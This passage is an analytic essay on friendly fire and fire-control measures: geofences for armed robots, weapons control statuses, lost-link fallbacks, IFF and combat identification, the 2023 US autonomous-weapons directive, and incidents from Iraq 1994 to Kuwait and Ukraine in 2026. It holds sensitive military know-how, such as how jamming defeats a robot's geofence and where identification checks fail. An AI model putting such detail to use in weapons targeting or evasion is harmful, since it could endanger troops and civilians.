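A fence that controls only where a vehicle drives will not stop it from shooting across its boundary. A military no-fire area excludes the effects of weapons as well as the weapons themselves, so the software has to check the aim point and leave a margin around it. In the patrol example, the weapon's error and effect alone require a margin of 100 metres.

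The check also depends on correct navigation. Suppose a robot's camera shows a target 400 metres to the north, 100 metres past the southern edge of a no-fire area. Jamming has corrupted the robot's navigation, so it calculates that it is 150 metres south of its true position. It therefore places the target 50 metres outside the area and permits the shot. The gun follows the camera, so despite the navigation error the robot hits a target that its geofence should have protected.

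Even with perfect navigation, the robot needs the current boundaries, which can be hard to send between computer systems. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) describes a problem with kill boxes that went unnoticed in American systems for about 15 years. Commanders publish airspace measures in an *airspace control order*, which they may update as often as 12 times a day at the start of a large operation. A 2004 manual on kill boxes assumed that the services would build the concept into their command systems.

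The agency responsible for the data format added a code for kill boxes to its 2006 version. The Air Force's planning system never adopted that version, because the Air Force decided in 2007 to replace the system and did not fund the upgrade. The replacement had still not arrived in 2022. The 2014 and 2018 editions of the manual contained instructions that the computers could not carry out, and the error was not discovered until a review in 2020.

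A joint test in 2021 produced a way to send kill boxes in the old format, but staff still had to track by hand whether each box was open to fire and which aircraft could use its airspace. Fillman and DeFore conclude that any untested digital link that people assume works puts the force at risk.

The article concerns command systems rather than robots, but a geofence would add another computer that must receive the same data. If a kill box closes early, a controller can tell a pilot by radio. With a robot, somebody must turn that message into a new boundary, send it and confirm that the robot is using it. A test of the geofence should include all these steps, since a robot that correctly applies yesterday's boundary can still fire on troops who moved overnight.

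Designers must also decide what happens when updates stop. One sensible rule is that permission to fire expires at a set time unless someone renews it, while prohibitions stay in force until someone cancels them. A broken link then makes the robot more restricted. The same reasoning supports setting areas and time limits before launching a weapon that will work without a link. The length of the permission still matters, because if it lasts an hour, friendly troops could enter the area after ten minutes and the robot would have permission to fire for another fifty.

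Some written rules, such as the self-defence exception to a no-fire area, are harder to put into software than a boundary. The exception requires a unit to recognise that it is under attack from inside the area and to use no more force than necessary. A robot without the exception would be simpler, and safer for friendly troops in the area. It might be destroyed because it could not shoot back, but losing an empty vehicle is easier to accept than losing a crew. The choice is harder if soldiers nearby rely on the robot to protect them.

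Many other measures require coordination instead of forbidding fire. At a unit boundary, for example, the robot's software could block the shot and prompt the operator to consult the neighbouring unit. The operator would still need a way to reach that unit and enough time to get an answer. If the robot had no link to its operator, it would have to treat the boundary as a ban on firing across it.

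### Two attacks on friendly drones

In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired at an American drone after asking its allies about it. The frigate had just reached the Red Sea to protect merchant ships from attacks by the Houthi movement in Yemen. It was part of a European Union mission and so, according to The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone*, was outside the command and communications structure of the American-led operation in the same waters.

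According to the German account, the crew saw an unidentified drone on the evening of 26 February. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) reports that the drone's transponder was off and that the crew asked nearby allies about it before firing. It is unclear how this inquiry failed. B2's *German dumpling in the Red Sea. An American drone targeted* (2024) infers that nobody replied, while The Maritime Executive reports that communications with the allies did not work.

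The *Hessen* fired two SM-2 missiles at the drone, an MQ-9 Reaper, but both missed and the drone continued its mission. DW cites a report in *Der Spiegel* that a technical defect caused the misses. If so, a malfunction saved the aircraft after the identification checks had failed. According to the German naval magazine marineforum, US Central Command controlled the drone, which was not part of the allied picture.

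Asking before firing was a reasonable precaution, but it could work only if the question reached someone who knew about the flight. If the two missions had exchanged a route or a restricted operations zone beforehand, the crew might not have needed to ask. But an operator who keeps a transponder off to avoid detection may not want to share the drone's route widely either.

Two years later, US agencies failed to keep track of one another's drones at home. On 25 February 2026 the military used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, close to the Mexican border. Reuters (2026) and CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* give that date, but *Our heads are exploding*, an Associated Press report (Funk and Toropin, 2026), gives 26 February.

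Early reports also differed on the type of drone. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega (2026) described the drone as an MQ-9 worth more than $30 million. US officials later told Altman and Newdick (2026), in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*, that it was a small drone, which rules out an MQ-9. Their report does not name the model.

In a joint statement, the Defense Department, the border agency and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace. The trade site DroneXL (2026) claims that the border agency had not told the military it was flying there. The joint statement does not confirm this, although the agencies promised to cooperate and communicate more to prevent similar incidents. Members of Congress also blamed poor coordination.

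According to CBS News, the FAA had already restricted flights around Fort Hancock before the incident and expanded the restriction afterward. Closing airspace keeps out unauthorized aircraft, but it may also make defenders quicker to assume that any aircraft inside is hostile. They therefore need a current list of everyone permitted to enter, including other government agencies.

Two weeks before, near El Paso, the border agency had itself fired a laser borrowed from the Army without coordinating with the FAA. Altman and Newdick cite several reports that the target was a Mylar balloon. The FAA planned to close the airspace over the city for ten days but reopened it after about eight hours, according to *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026). In September, Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable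 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026) reported that the military had since used a laser to disable three more drones along the border.

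## Setting who may fire, at what, and what happens when orders stop

Lines and areas on a map show where a crew may fire, but not whether it may shoot at a particular aircraft in open airspace. Air defence commanders decide that with a *weapons control status*, a standing order that applies to every contact until someone changes it. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists it as one of three tools for managing an air battle, along with air defence warning conditions, which rate how likely an attack is, and fire control orders, which apply to particular targets.

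### Three orders for the same aircraft

Suppose a missile battery guards an airfield. Its radar picks up an aircraft 30 kilometres away, flying towards the airfield at 200 metres per second. The aircraft does not answer an IFF challenge, and it is outside the corridor that friendly pilots should be using.

Under *weapons hold*, the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a higher commander's order, so it tracks and reports the aircraft. Under *weapons tight*, the crew may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, so it keeps looking for evidence. Under *weapons free*, the crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, so it may shoot at once.

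| What the crew knows | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is friendly | No fire | No fire | No fire |
| Its identity is unknown | No fire without an order | No fire without an order | May fire |
| It is hostile | No fire without an order | May fire | May fire |
| It is attacking the battery | May fire in self-defence | May fire | May fire |

An unidentified aircraft is equally safe under weapons hold and weapons tight. Once the crew decides that the aircraft is hostile, it may fire under tight but still needs an order under hold. Hold suits a commander who doubts the crews' identifications or fears that one mistaken shot could start a war. Under weapons free, friendly pilots have to show that they are friendly, so a broken transponder can get them killed.

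Weapons hold is easy to confuse with *hold fire*, an emergency order about a single target. A crew that hears "hold fire" must stop shooting at that target and, if possible, destroy any missile it has already fired.

### Authority, rules and evidence

Even when the status permits a shot, someone must also have *engagement authority*, the power to decide that a weapon will engage a target. In American practice, the area air defence commander, who runs air defence across a theatre, can delegate this authority to lower control centres within limits. According to the U.S. Air Force, those limits depend on the threat and on how complex the engagements are. Commanders often delegate the defence of single sites, including against small drones, to the individual services. A drone that appears 2 kilometres away at 40 metres per second arrives in 50 seconds, so a distant headquarters may not have time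 to answer. The local crew decides faster but usually knows less about friendly flights elsewhere.

*Rules of engagement* set out when units may use force and how much, for legal and political reasons as well as military ones. They might forbid shots across a border, even at an aircraft that everyone agrees is hostile.

*Identification criteria* set the evidence a crew needs before it calls a contact friendly or hostile, and they can change what a weapons status means. If the crew needs a visual sighting or a controller's confirmation to call a contact hostile, weapons tight protects a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder well. But if any fast aircraft outside the corridor counts as hostile when it fails to answer IFF, the crew may shoot it down even under weapons tight, and the friendly pilot is in almost as much danger as under weapons free. An investigator therefore needs to know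 the criteria as well as the status to judge how careful the crew had to be.

Units may fire in self-defence even under weapons hold. US commanders keep the right to defend their units against an attack (a "hostile act") or the threat of an imminent one ("demonstrated hostile intent"). Without this exception, crews under a restrictive status could not fire back at an enemy who was bombing them. But the person who invokes self-defence is often frightened and short of information.

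In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot near Kandahar saw gunfire on the ground and took it for an attack. A controller told him to hold fire. The pilot said he was acting in self-defence and dropped a bomb, killing four Canadian soldiers who were training with live ammunition. The order to hold fire was correct and reached him in time, but did not prevent the attack because he believed, or at least claimed, that the self-defence exception applied. Commanders can narrow this exception for forces that have an alternative to shooting. A pilot can often fly out of range, while a battery guarding an airfield has to stay.

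### Many friendly aircraft or few

A restrictive status puts fewer friendly aircraft and pilots at risk than a permissive one, but it lets more attackers through. Air defenders call the attackers that get through *leakers*. The balance between the two risks depends heavily on who is flying.

Suppose that out of every 100 friendly aircraft, crews identify 90 correctly, mistake one for an enemy and fail to identify nine. Out of every 100 enemy aircraft, they identify 60 correctly, mistake one for a friend and fail to identify 39. They fire whenever the status permits it, and every shot hits. These rates are invented, but they show how the mix of aircraft changes the result:

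| Aircraft in the area | Status | Friendly aircraft shot down | Leakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 friendly, 5 enemy | Tight | 2 | 2 |
| 200 friendly, 5 enemy | Free | 20 | 0.05 |
| 5 friendly, 200 enemy | Tight | 0.05 | 80 |
| 5 friendly, 200 enemy | Free | 0.5 | 2 |

When friendly aircraft dominate, changing from weapons tight to weapons free stops about two more attackers, but 18 more friendly aircraft are lost. When enemy aircraft dominate, the same change stops 78 more attackers, and average friendly losses rise by less than 0.5 aircraft. The crews are equally skilled in both cases. The results differ because an unidentified aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of being hostile in the first case and over a 99 per cent chance in the second.

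The 1991 coalition controlled the air, so it could accept very restrictive rules. Its fighters could also catch some of the attackers that got through. A side with few aircraft and no second line of defence has more reason to choose weapons free, although its own pilots may then have to stay on the ground or keep well away from its batteries.

Small drones complicate the choice because both sides may fly large numbers of them over the same ground. Losing a cheap friendly drone matters far less than losing a helicopter and its crew, which favours a permissive status for drones alone. Commanders can set a status for one type of target, one area or one period, so they might order weapons free against small drones near an airfield and weapons tight against everything else. This protects friendly helicopters only if the battery can tell them from drones.

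### Losing contact with headquarters

Air defenders say a unit operates *autonomously* when its commander takes full responsibility for engagements, as he must if he loses all contact with higher headquarters. The word doesn't refer to machines here. The commander still has his last orders, but he can't know whether they still apply.

Suppose headquarters orders an air-defense battery to weapons free at 02:00 because of an enemy raid, and the radio link fails at 02:10. At 02:20 headquarters changes the status to weapons tight because friendly bombers will return at 02:30, but the battery never receives the message. If the battery keeps its last status, it may shoot down the bombers. If it switches to weapons tight whenever it loses contact, the bombers are safer, but unidentified attackers can get through. An enemy who knows which rule the battery follows can jam the link, either to help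 its attackers get through or to leave the battery at weapons free until it fires on its own side.

An expiry time, like the one suggested for a robot's permission to fire, would help here too. Planners could base it on the friendly flight schedule. For example, headquarters could order weapons free until 02:20, so that the battery returns to weapons tight before the bombers come within range. But very short permissions need frequent renewal, which is hardest when the enemy is jamming the radio.

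When a crew loses its link, weapons tight is often a more workable fallback than weapons hold, because the crew can still engage aircraft it identifies as hostile. Under hold, it can't receive an order to fire, so it can fire only in self-defence. Planners who choose hold should specify whether self-defence covers only the battery or also the airfield it guards.

A rule for what to do when orders stop helps only once the crew realizes that its radio link has failed and that headquarters isn't just silent. If headquarters sends a test message every five minutes, and the crew declares the link lost after missing two, the crew may follow an outdated order for up to ten minutes. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 120 kilometres in that time.

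### From an order to a machine setting

Many air defence systems can carry out such orders with little human help. In *semi-automatic* mode, the system tracks objects and recommends shots, and an operator approves each one. In *automatic* mode, it fires at anything that meets its firing conditions unless an operator stops it. American Patriot crews relied heavily on automation in 2003, when their missiles killed three allied airmen.

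Crews can also prepare rule sets and activate them when the threat changes. Aegis, the air defence system on many American warships, lets them do this with what the Navy calls doctrine statements.

Take the order "Until 04:00, weapons free against small drones within 5 kilometres of the airfield; weapons tight against everything else." An operator might enter it like this:

- **Mode:** automatic for small drones, semi-automatic for other targets.
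- **Target type:** an object counts as a small drone if it flies below 500 metres and slower than 60 metres per second and returns a weak radar echo.
- **Identity:** the object has not answered an IFF challenge.
- **Area and time:** the object is within 5 kilometres, and the time is before 04:00.
- **Exclusion:** the object is outside the corridor for friendly drones.

The order refers to drones, but the radar measures speed, height and echo. A friendly helicopter hovering behind trees is slow and low, and the trees may weaken its echo. If they do and its transponder is off, the helicopter meets every condition, and the system fires at its crew of two. Narrower limits would protect the helicopter better but let larger or faster drones through.

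Switching the rule off matters as much as writing it correctly. If headquarters orders weapons tight against all targets at 03:00 and nobody switches off the drone rule, the battery will keep firing automatically for another hour. The officer who acknowledged the order may believe the battery is following it. Someone therefore has to check the setting on the machine before the change of status is complete.

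### What a fixed condition leaves out

An experienced officer can use facts that nobody thought to put in the rule. If an unidentified aircraft is trailing smoke and heading for the runway with its wheels down, the officer may infer that it is a damaged friendly aircraft trying to land, even though it is outside the corridor and not responding to IFF. A rule based only on identity and position would treat it as a target. Programmers could add an exception for lowered wheels if a sensor could detect them, but they can't list every innocent explanation in advance. Hostile intent is especially hard to reduce to measurements, because a bomber on its attack run and a pilot looking for somewhere to land can have the same speed and heading.

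Leaving room for judgement is not always safer. The pilot near Kandahar had wide discretion and still bombed friendly troops. Planners can test a fixed rule before using it by running recordings of past friendly flights through the software. If 12 of 1,000 flights would have met the conditions for firing, they can change the rule before it endangers anyone. They can't test a tired lieutenant's judgement nearly as thoroughly. However, the recordings contain only situations that have already occurred, and a mistake in the rule affects every battery that uses it, while a lieutenant's mistake affects only his own.

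Commanders can therefore reserve automatic fire for cases where human judgement adds little. A ballistic missile may leave only seconds for a decision, and no friendly aircraft flies like one. Aircraft leave more time to decide and their identity is less certain, so semi-automatic mode suits them better. This division protects friendly pilots only if the system does not mistake their aircraft for missiles.

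### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target, so it can permit automatic fire. It does require safeguards to reduce unintended engagements.

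A weapon must complete its engagements within the period and area its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The interface must show operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, give clear feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Operators of a battery that meets these requirements should find it hard to overlook a drone rule that is still running.

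The 2023 text has no separate rule for lost communications. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. A weapon that reaches the limits of its task without a link can't consult an operator, so it has to stop. But no clause expressly requires it to stop if the link fails while it is still within those limits. Friendly troops who enter the area after the link fails depend on limits set beforehand.

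Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary responsible for research at the first and the one responsible for acquisition at the second. Before development, they must verify, among other things, that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", a term broad enough to include friendly forces. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous under this rule. A substantial change to an approved weapon's targets or operating environment can require a new review, so a crew can't assume that a new target filter is a routine adjustment.

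Under the directive, operator-supervised weapons do not need senior review if they defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks and engage equipment rather than people. A similar exemption covers the defence of unmanned vehicles. The Phalanx gun would normally qualify, and a Patriot battery guarding an airbase seems to as well. Senior officials may therefore never review the kind of weapon that shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's design and testing requirements, and their supervisors can intervene when there is time. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

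In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) calls the 2023 text the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly the department applies the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a defence official declined to discuss individual systems. Few weapons may have needed review, or the department may have kept the reviews secret.

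Before fielding, the senior reviewers must also verify that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its environment, data and use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed ten officials who worked on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The projects included decision aids as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the answers don't show that anyone broke the directive.

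The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the memorandum also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. The 90-day deadline passed in September, and no new version appears to be public. The 2023 text is therefore the latest available, but it may no longer be in force, because the Pentagon could have replaced it without an announcement, just as it revised its targeting doctrine in April.

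According to NDTV, that doctrine includes a warning that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx has autonomously selected and struck targets for decades, so the official's claim is true only if "AI technologies" excludes older automation.

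## Telling friend from foe

An order to fire only at identified enemies protects a friendly aircraft only if the crew can tell it from an enemy one. *Combat identification* is deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Crews use three kinds of evidence. *Cooperative* evidence comes from the object, which answers a radio challenge, reports its position or carries a marking. *Non-cooperative* evidence is what the crew can observe without the object's help, such as its shape, radar echo, heat or movement. *Procedural* evidence comes from comparing where and when the object appears with the plan for friendly forces.

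The signs used to identify an aircraft often disagree. An aircraft with a dead transponder that is outside its corridor may still have a shape that any friendly pilot would recognise, but an air-defence crew 30 kilometres away can't see it.

### What an IFF reply proves

Military IFF uses encryption to make replies hard for an enemy to fake. The interrogator, which sends the challenge, and the transponder, which answers it, share a secret key that their users change regularly. A transponder without the current key can't work out the right answer, so a valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

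The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile than a valid reply is that it is friendly. A friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken, switched off, or loaded with yesterday's key, or its wing may block the antenna during a turn. Replies from several aircraft can overlap, sometimes the interrogator has failed, and airliners don't have the key at all.

Suppose friendly aircraft answer 95 per cent of challenges and enemies never do. If a crew challenges 100 friends and 100 enemies, 105 aircraft stay silent and 100 of them are enemies, so silence is a good sign of an enemy. If the crew challenges 4,000 friends and one enemy with the same equipment, 201 aircraft stay silent and 200 of them are friends, so a silent aircraft is almost certainly friendly.

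Real equipment can be less reliable than this. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq and found that Mode 4, the encrypted IFF of the time, "performed very poorly". Mode 4 had also done badly in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that no one had fixed it permanently. American and other NATO forces have since adopted a newer encrypted version, Mode 5, but a transponder that is switched off still sends no reply.

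A reply can occasionally mislead too. At 100 kilometres, a radio beam two degrees wide is about 3.5 kilometres across. If a friend and an enemy fly side by side inside it, the system may attach the friend's reply to the enemy.

Position reports over a data link give more information than a yes-or-no reply, since each aircraft transmits its identity and position. The receiving crew still has to match the report to the right object on its radar. The Defense Science Board warned that the major air defence systems lacked the links and software to routinely share and match their tracks, although people assumed they were doing so. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak connection to its own battalion headquarters.

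Soldiers on the ground also use coloured panels, painted symbols, tape and infrared lights. These are cheap and need no network, but mud can cover them, thermal sights don't show paint, and the enemy can copy any marking they have seen.

### Recognising a type and knowing its owner

Crews can usually detect an object long before they can identify it. In 1958 John Johnson, an engineer at the US Army's night vision laboratory, measured how much detail observers needed for each task. His results are usually expressed as the number of pairs of light and dark lines that the sensor could resolve across the object's smallest dimension. For a 50 per cent chance of success, observers needed about one pair to detect an object, four to recognise its class (a tank rather than a lorry, for example) and 6.4 to identify the model.

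Two pixels can show one line pair at best. Consider a vehicle 2.3 metres high and a camera in which each pixel covers a tenth of a metre at a distance of one kilometre. Ignoring haze and blur, the limits are:

| Task | Pixels across the vehicle | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an object | 2 | 11.5 km |
| Recognise a tank | 8 | 2.9 km |
| Identify the model | about 13 | 1.8 km |

A weapon with a range of five kilometres can therefore hit many things that its crew can't yet identify. Dust or rain shortens all three distances, and a vehicle behind a wall may show only its turret.

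Radar can recognise some aircraft from much farther away. The spinning blades inside a jet engine change the echo in a pattern that depends on the engine, but this works only when the radar has a suitable view into the intake or exhaust. Heat and movement are less specific. A hot engine shows that somebody has been driving the vehicle, but not who, and a steep dive may mean an attack or an emergency.

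Even with a perfect view, a crew may be able to identify only the model of an aircraft or vehicle, not which side is using it. Allies, neutrals and enemies can buy the same aircraft, and armies use captured vehicles. Crews rely on plans and position reports to tell which side it belongs to, but a plan can omit a friendly aircraft or vehicle, as the crew of the *Hessen* found in the Red Sea.

### Four thousand friends for every enemy

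How far a crew can trust a hostile label depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying. During 30 days of the 2003 war, Patriot crews in Iraq engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. That is about 4,600 friendly flights for each missile, which the Defense Science Board rounded to 4,000 to 1.

Suppose a rule labels 99 per cent of enemies as hostile, but also 0.1 per cent of friends. If there are 4,000 friends for every enemy, the rule produces about four false hostile labels for every correct one, so about four in five objects labelled hostile are friends.

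If *N* is the number of friends for each enemy, the share of hostile labels that are correct is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.001 × *N*).

| Friends for each enemy | Hostile labels that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 20% |

A tester who uses equal numbers of friends and enemies would get the result in the first row and might think the rule nearly perfect. When friends outnumber enemies 4,000 to 1, the rule could mislabel no more than about one friend in 400,000 if friends are to make up only 1 per cent of those it labels hostile.

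These error rates are illustrative, not Patriot's. Patriot crews fired at two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. But they engaged only nine missiles, so friendly aircraft made up 2 of their 11 targets, or 18 per cent. Sorties are only a rough measure of opportunities for error. About 60 Patriot units were in the field, several of which might observe the same aircraft many times, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations in the millions. On the other hand, an airliner-sized tanker circling far to the rear is unlikely to resemble a missile on any radar, so counting every sortie equally exaggerates the number of plausible mistakes.

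Procedures can help by reducing the number of friendly aircraft a crew has to identify. If agreed corridors let the crew safely set aside 95 per cent of friendly flights, 200 friends remain for each enemy instead of 4,000. The same rule then mislabels 0.2 friends for each enemy, and the share of aircraft labelled hostile that are actually friendly falls from about 80 to 17 per cent. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors as well as repairs to IFF.

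### When two checks share a fault

A second check can help even more. Suppose it mislabels 1 per cent of friends, ten times the first rule's rate, and correctly identifies 99 per cent of enemies. The crew fires only if both checks indicate an enemy. If the checks are independent, the second also mislabels only 1 per cent of the four mislabelled friends, leaving 0.04 friends for every 0.98 enemies. Friends now make up about 4 per cent of hostile labels, but the crew misses 2 per cent of enemies instead of 1.

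Combining identification evidence works only if the sources are independent. A failed generator can silence both an aircraft's transponder and its data link, so a crew that treats the missing IFF reply and the missing position report as separate evidence may be counting one failure twice.

The next table shows what happens when some of the first check's mistakes come from a fault that always makes the second check wrong too. The remaining mistakes are independent.

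| First-check mistakes with a shared cause | Friends left per enemy | Friends among hostile labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 31% |
| 50% | 2.02 | 67% |
| All | 4.00 | 80% |

Even a small overlap in the errors of two checks removes much of the benefit of the second. When every mistake has a shared cause, the second check catches none of the friends that the first mislabeled as hostile, so the hostile label is no more trustworthy than before. Measuring each check separately won't reveal this, because both can have low error rates and still fail on the same aircraft.

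Adding a second operator doesn't guarantee an independent check. An operator who looks at the same wrong symbol, or has already heard a colleague call the target hostile, starts from the first operator's mistake.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French, Turkish and Kurdish personnel working on an operation to protect the Kurds. The weather was clear, no Iraqi aircraft was attacking anyone, and the crew of an AWACS radar aircraft was watching the area.

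Every kind of identification failed that morning. The fighter pilots believed theirs would be the first aircraft into the zone that day, and their flight schedule did not list the helicopters' movements. The helicopter crews were using an IFF code meant for flights outside the zone because nobody had told them to change it. When the lead fighter pilot tried the encrypted mode, he briefly got a friendly response, then none. Investigators could not establish why it failed. The helicopters and fighters were on different radio frequencies, so their crews never spoke to each other.

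The pilots then flew past for a closer look. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried large fuel tanks on stub wings, which made their outline more like a Hind's, and he was flying fast above them. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied that he could see two helicopters but did not say what type, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation. The pilots told the AWACS crew that they were engaging. That crew had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier, but nobody aboard stopped the attack.

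The Air Force's accident investigation found that the pilots had misidentified the helicopters, that the AWACS crew had failed to act on what it knew, that commanders had not properly included Army helicopters in the air plan, and that IFF had not worked.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, asks why so many trained people involved in the shootdown behaved in ways that seemed reasonable to them. He argues that the pilots saw what they expected to see. The view was ambiguous, they had just practised for encounters with hostile aircraft, and they had good reason to think that no friendly aircraft were there. Several members of the AWACS crew could have intervened, but each could assume that someone else was responsible.

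Snook's broader explanation is what he calls *practical drift*, in which units gradually replace written procedures with habits that suit their daily work. The helicopter crews and fighter pilots had each developed workable routines, and on most days they didn't need to coordinate closely. But each group assumed the others still followed the original rules, and this mismatch became dangerous only when they met.

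The explanation fits the evidence well, although drift is easier to identify after an accident than before one, since most organisations depart from their written rules somewhere. It also shows how checks that look separate can fail for the same reason. Poor integration of the helicopters into the air plan left the wrong IFF code in use, kept the crews on different frequencies and made the pilots expect an enemy. That expectation then influenced the visual check, which should have caught the other mistakes.

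### The losses over Kuwait and near Oman

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait early on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. The statement does not identify the weapon or who fired it.

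The claim that a fighter was responsible comes from unnamed sources quoted in the press. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, cites a US official as saying that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles at the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also points to at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, and its sources no longer favoured surface-to-air fire as the explanation. Janes, a defence publisher, calls the single-fighter account uncorroborated. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three losses as friendly fire without naming a shooter.

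A former US Air Force fighter pilot told the magazine that the incident was "perplexing". He said a pilot who meets an unknown aircraft beyond visual range should first send an IFF challenge and, if no friendly reply comes back, identify it by sight. He thought the crews' survival suggested that someone had fired small heat-seeking missiles from behind. If so, the shooter may have been close enough to identify the aircraft by sight, but this is an inference by someone outside the investigation.

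It is also unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF on. The former pilot argued that a silent transponder would not have justified firing without signs of hostile intent. That would be true under a restrictive control status, but a crew under weapons free needs much less evidence to fire. The public accounts do not give the Kuwaiti control status that morning.

Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that this happened the day before. Enemies probably made up a much larger share of the aircraft than they had over Iraq in 2003, so an unknown aircraft was more likely to be hostile. This makes the mistake easier to understand, though a good visual check should still distinguish an F-15E from an Iranian drone. If one pilot did shoot at all three F-15Es, he may have misidentified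 the formation once and then repeated the error with each missile.

An American F-16 went down near Oman on 4 December 2026, and the cause has not been established. The pilot ejected and US forces rescued him in good condition. *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*, a Reuters report of 6 December in The Jerusalem Post, says unnamed sources told several American news outlets that investigators were considering friendly fire. IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) says hostile fire and mechanical failure also remained possible.

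### Drones without transponders

Most small drones don't carry military IFF. A transponder adds weight, drains the battery and can be expensive compared with the airframe. If a drone crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy may also capture the transponder and, unless the drone erases them, its cryptographic keys.

Ukrainian soldiers therefore sometimes destroy their own drones. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, relays a Business Insider report in which soldiers described firing at any drone they saw, jamming every frequency or cutting the fibre-optic cables that control some drones. One soldier said everyone in his unit carried scissors to cut the cables. The number of losses is unknown. Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. His company sells replacements, but he defended the practice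 because a drone approaching from less than 100 metres away may be worth shooting down whatever it is.

At 25 metres per second, a drone covers that distance in four seconds. The stakes also favour shooting. If a soldier values his life at 1,000 times the price of a friendly drone, and a hostile drone would certainly kill him, he should fire when the chance that it is hostile is above about 0.1 per cent. The calculation changes if his jammer also brings down a drone that another unit needs to stop an attack, or if an expensive munition is involved.

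In January 2026, a Ukrainian crew using interceptor drones shot down a Ukrainian Switchblade 600, an American-made munition that circles before it attacks, after mistaking it for a Russian V2U. In an explanation carried by the outlet Новини Донбасу (News of Donbas), Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio and electronic warfare, said the munition was launched at an important target but Ukrainian jamming cut its control link. By his account, it flew back to a reserve point and began circling near Ukrainian positions. A monitoring system then wrongly marked it as hostile, and the crew intercepted it.

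In Beskrestnov's account, the jamming removed several clues at once. The operator could no longer steer the munition, it was away from its planned route, and its circling could look like a search for Ukrainian targets. In principle, the crew could separately check the drone by sight, but Beskrestnov notes that different drones look very alike and that crews have only seconds to decide. The hostile mark also led them to expect an enemy drone. This is a single account, but it is a plausible example of one fault causing several checks to fail.

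Operators can warn neighbouring units when and from which direction their drones will pass. Ukraine's Delta battle management system lets more units see this information through a shared map, which has a layer for tracking and managing Ukrainian drones. UNIAN says the layer may reduce friendly fire but reports no measurements of the effect. As in any tracking system, the positions can be out of date, and the shared map can spread a mistaken "hostile" label as quickly as a correct one. Delta is most useful if crews can also see whether a label comes from a radio report or a guess.

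The problem also occurs outside Ukraine. An unnamed US official quoted by IBTimes UK said that aircraft protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz have to get close to drones and missiles in flight, so "it's hard to tell what's what". The official said incidents that nearly ended in friendly fire were common there.

### An enemy taken for a friend

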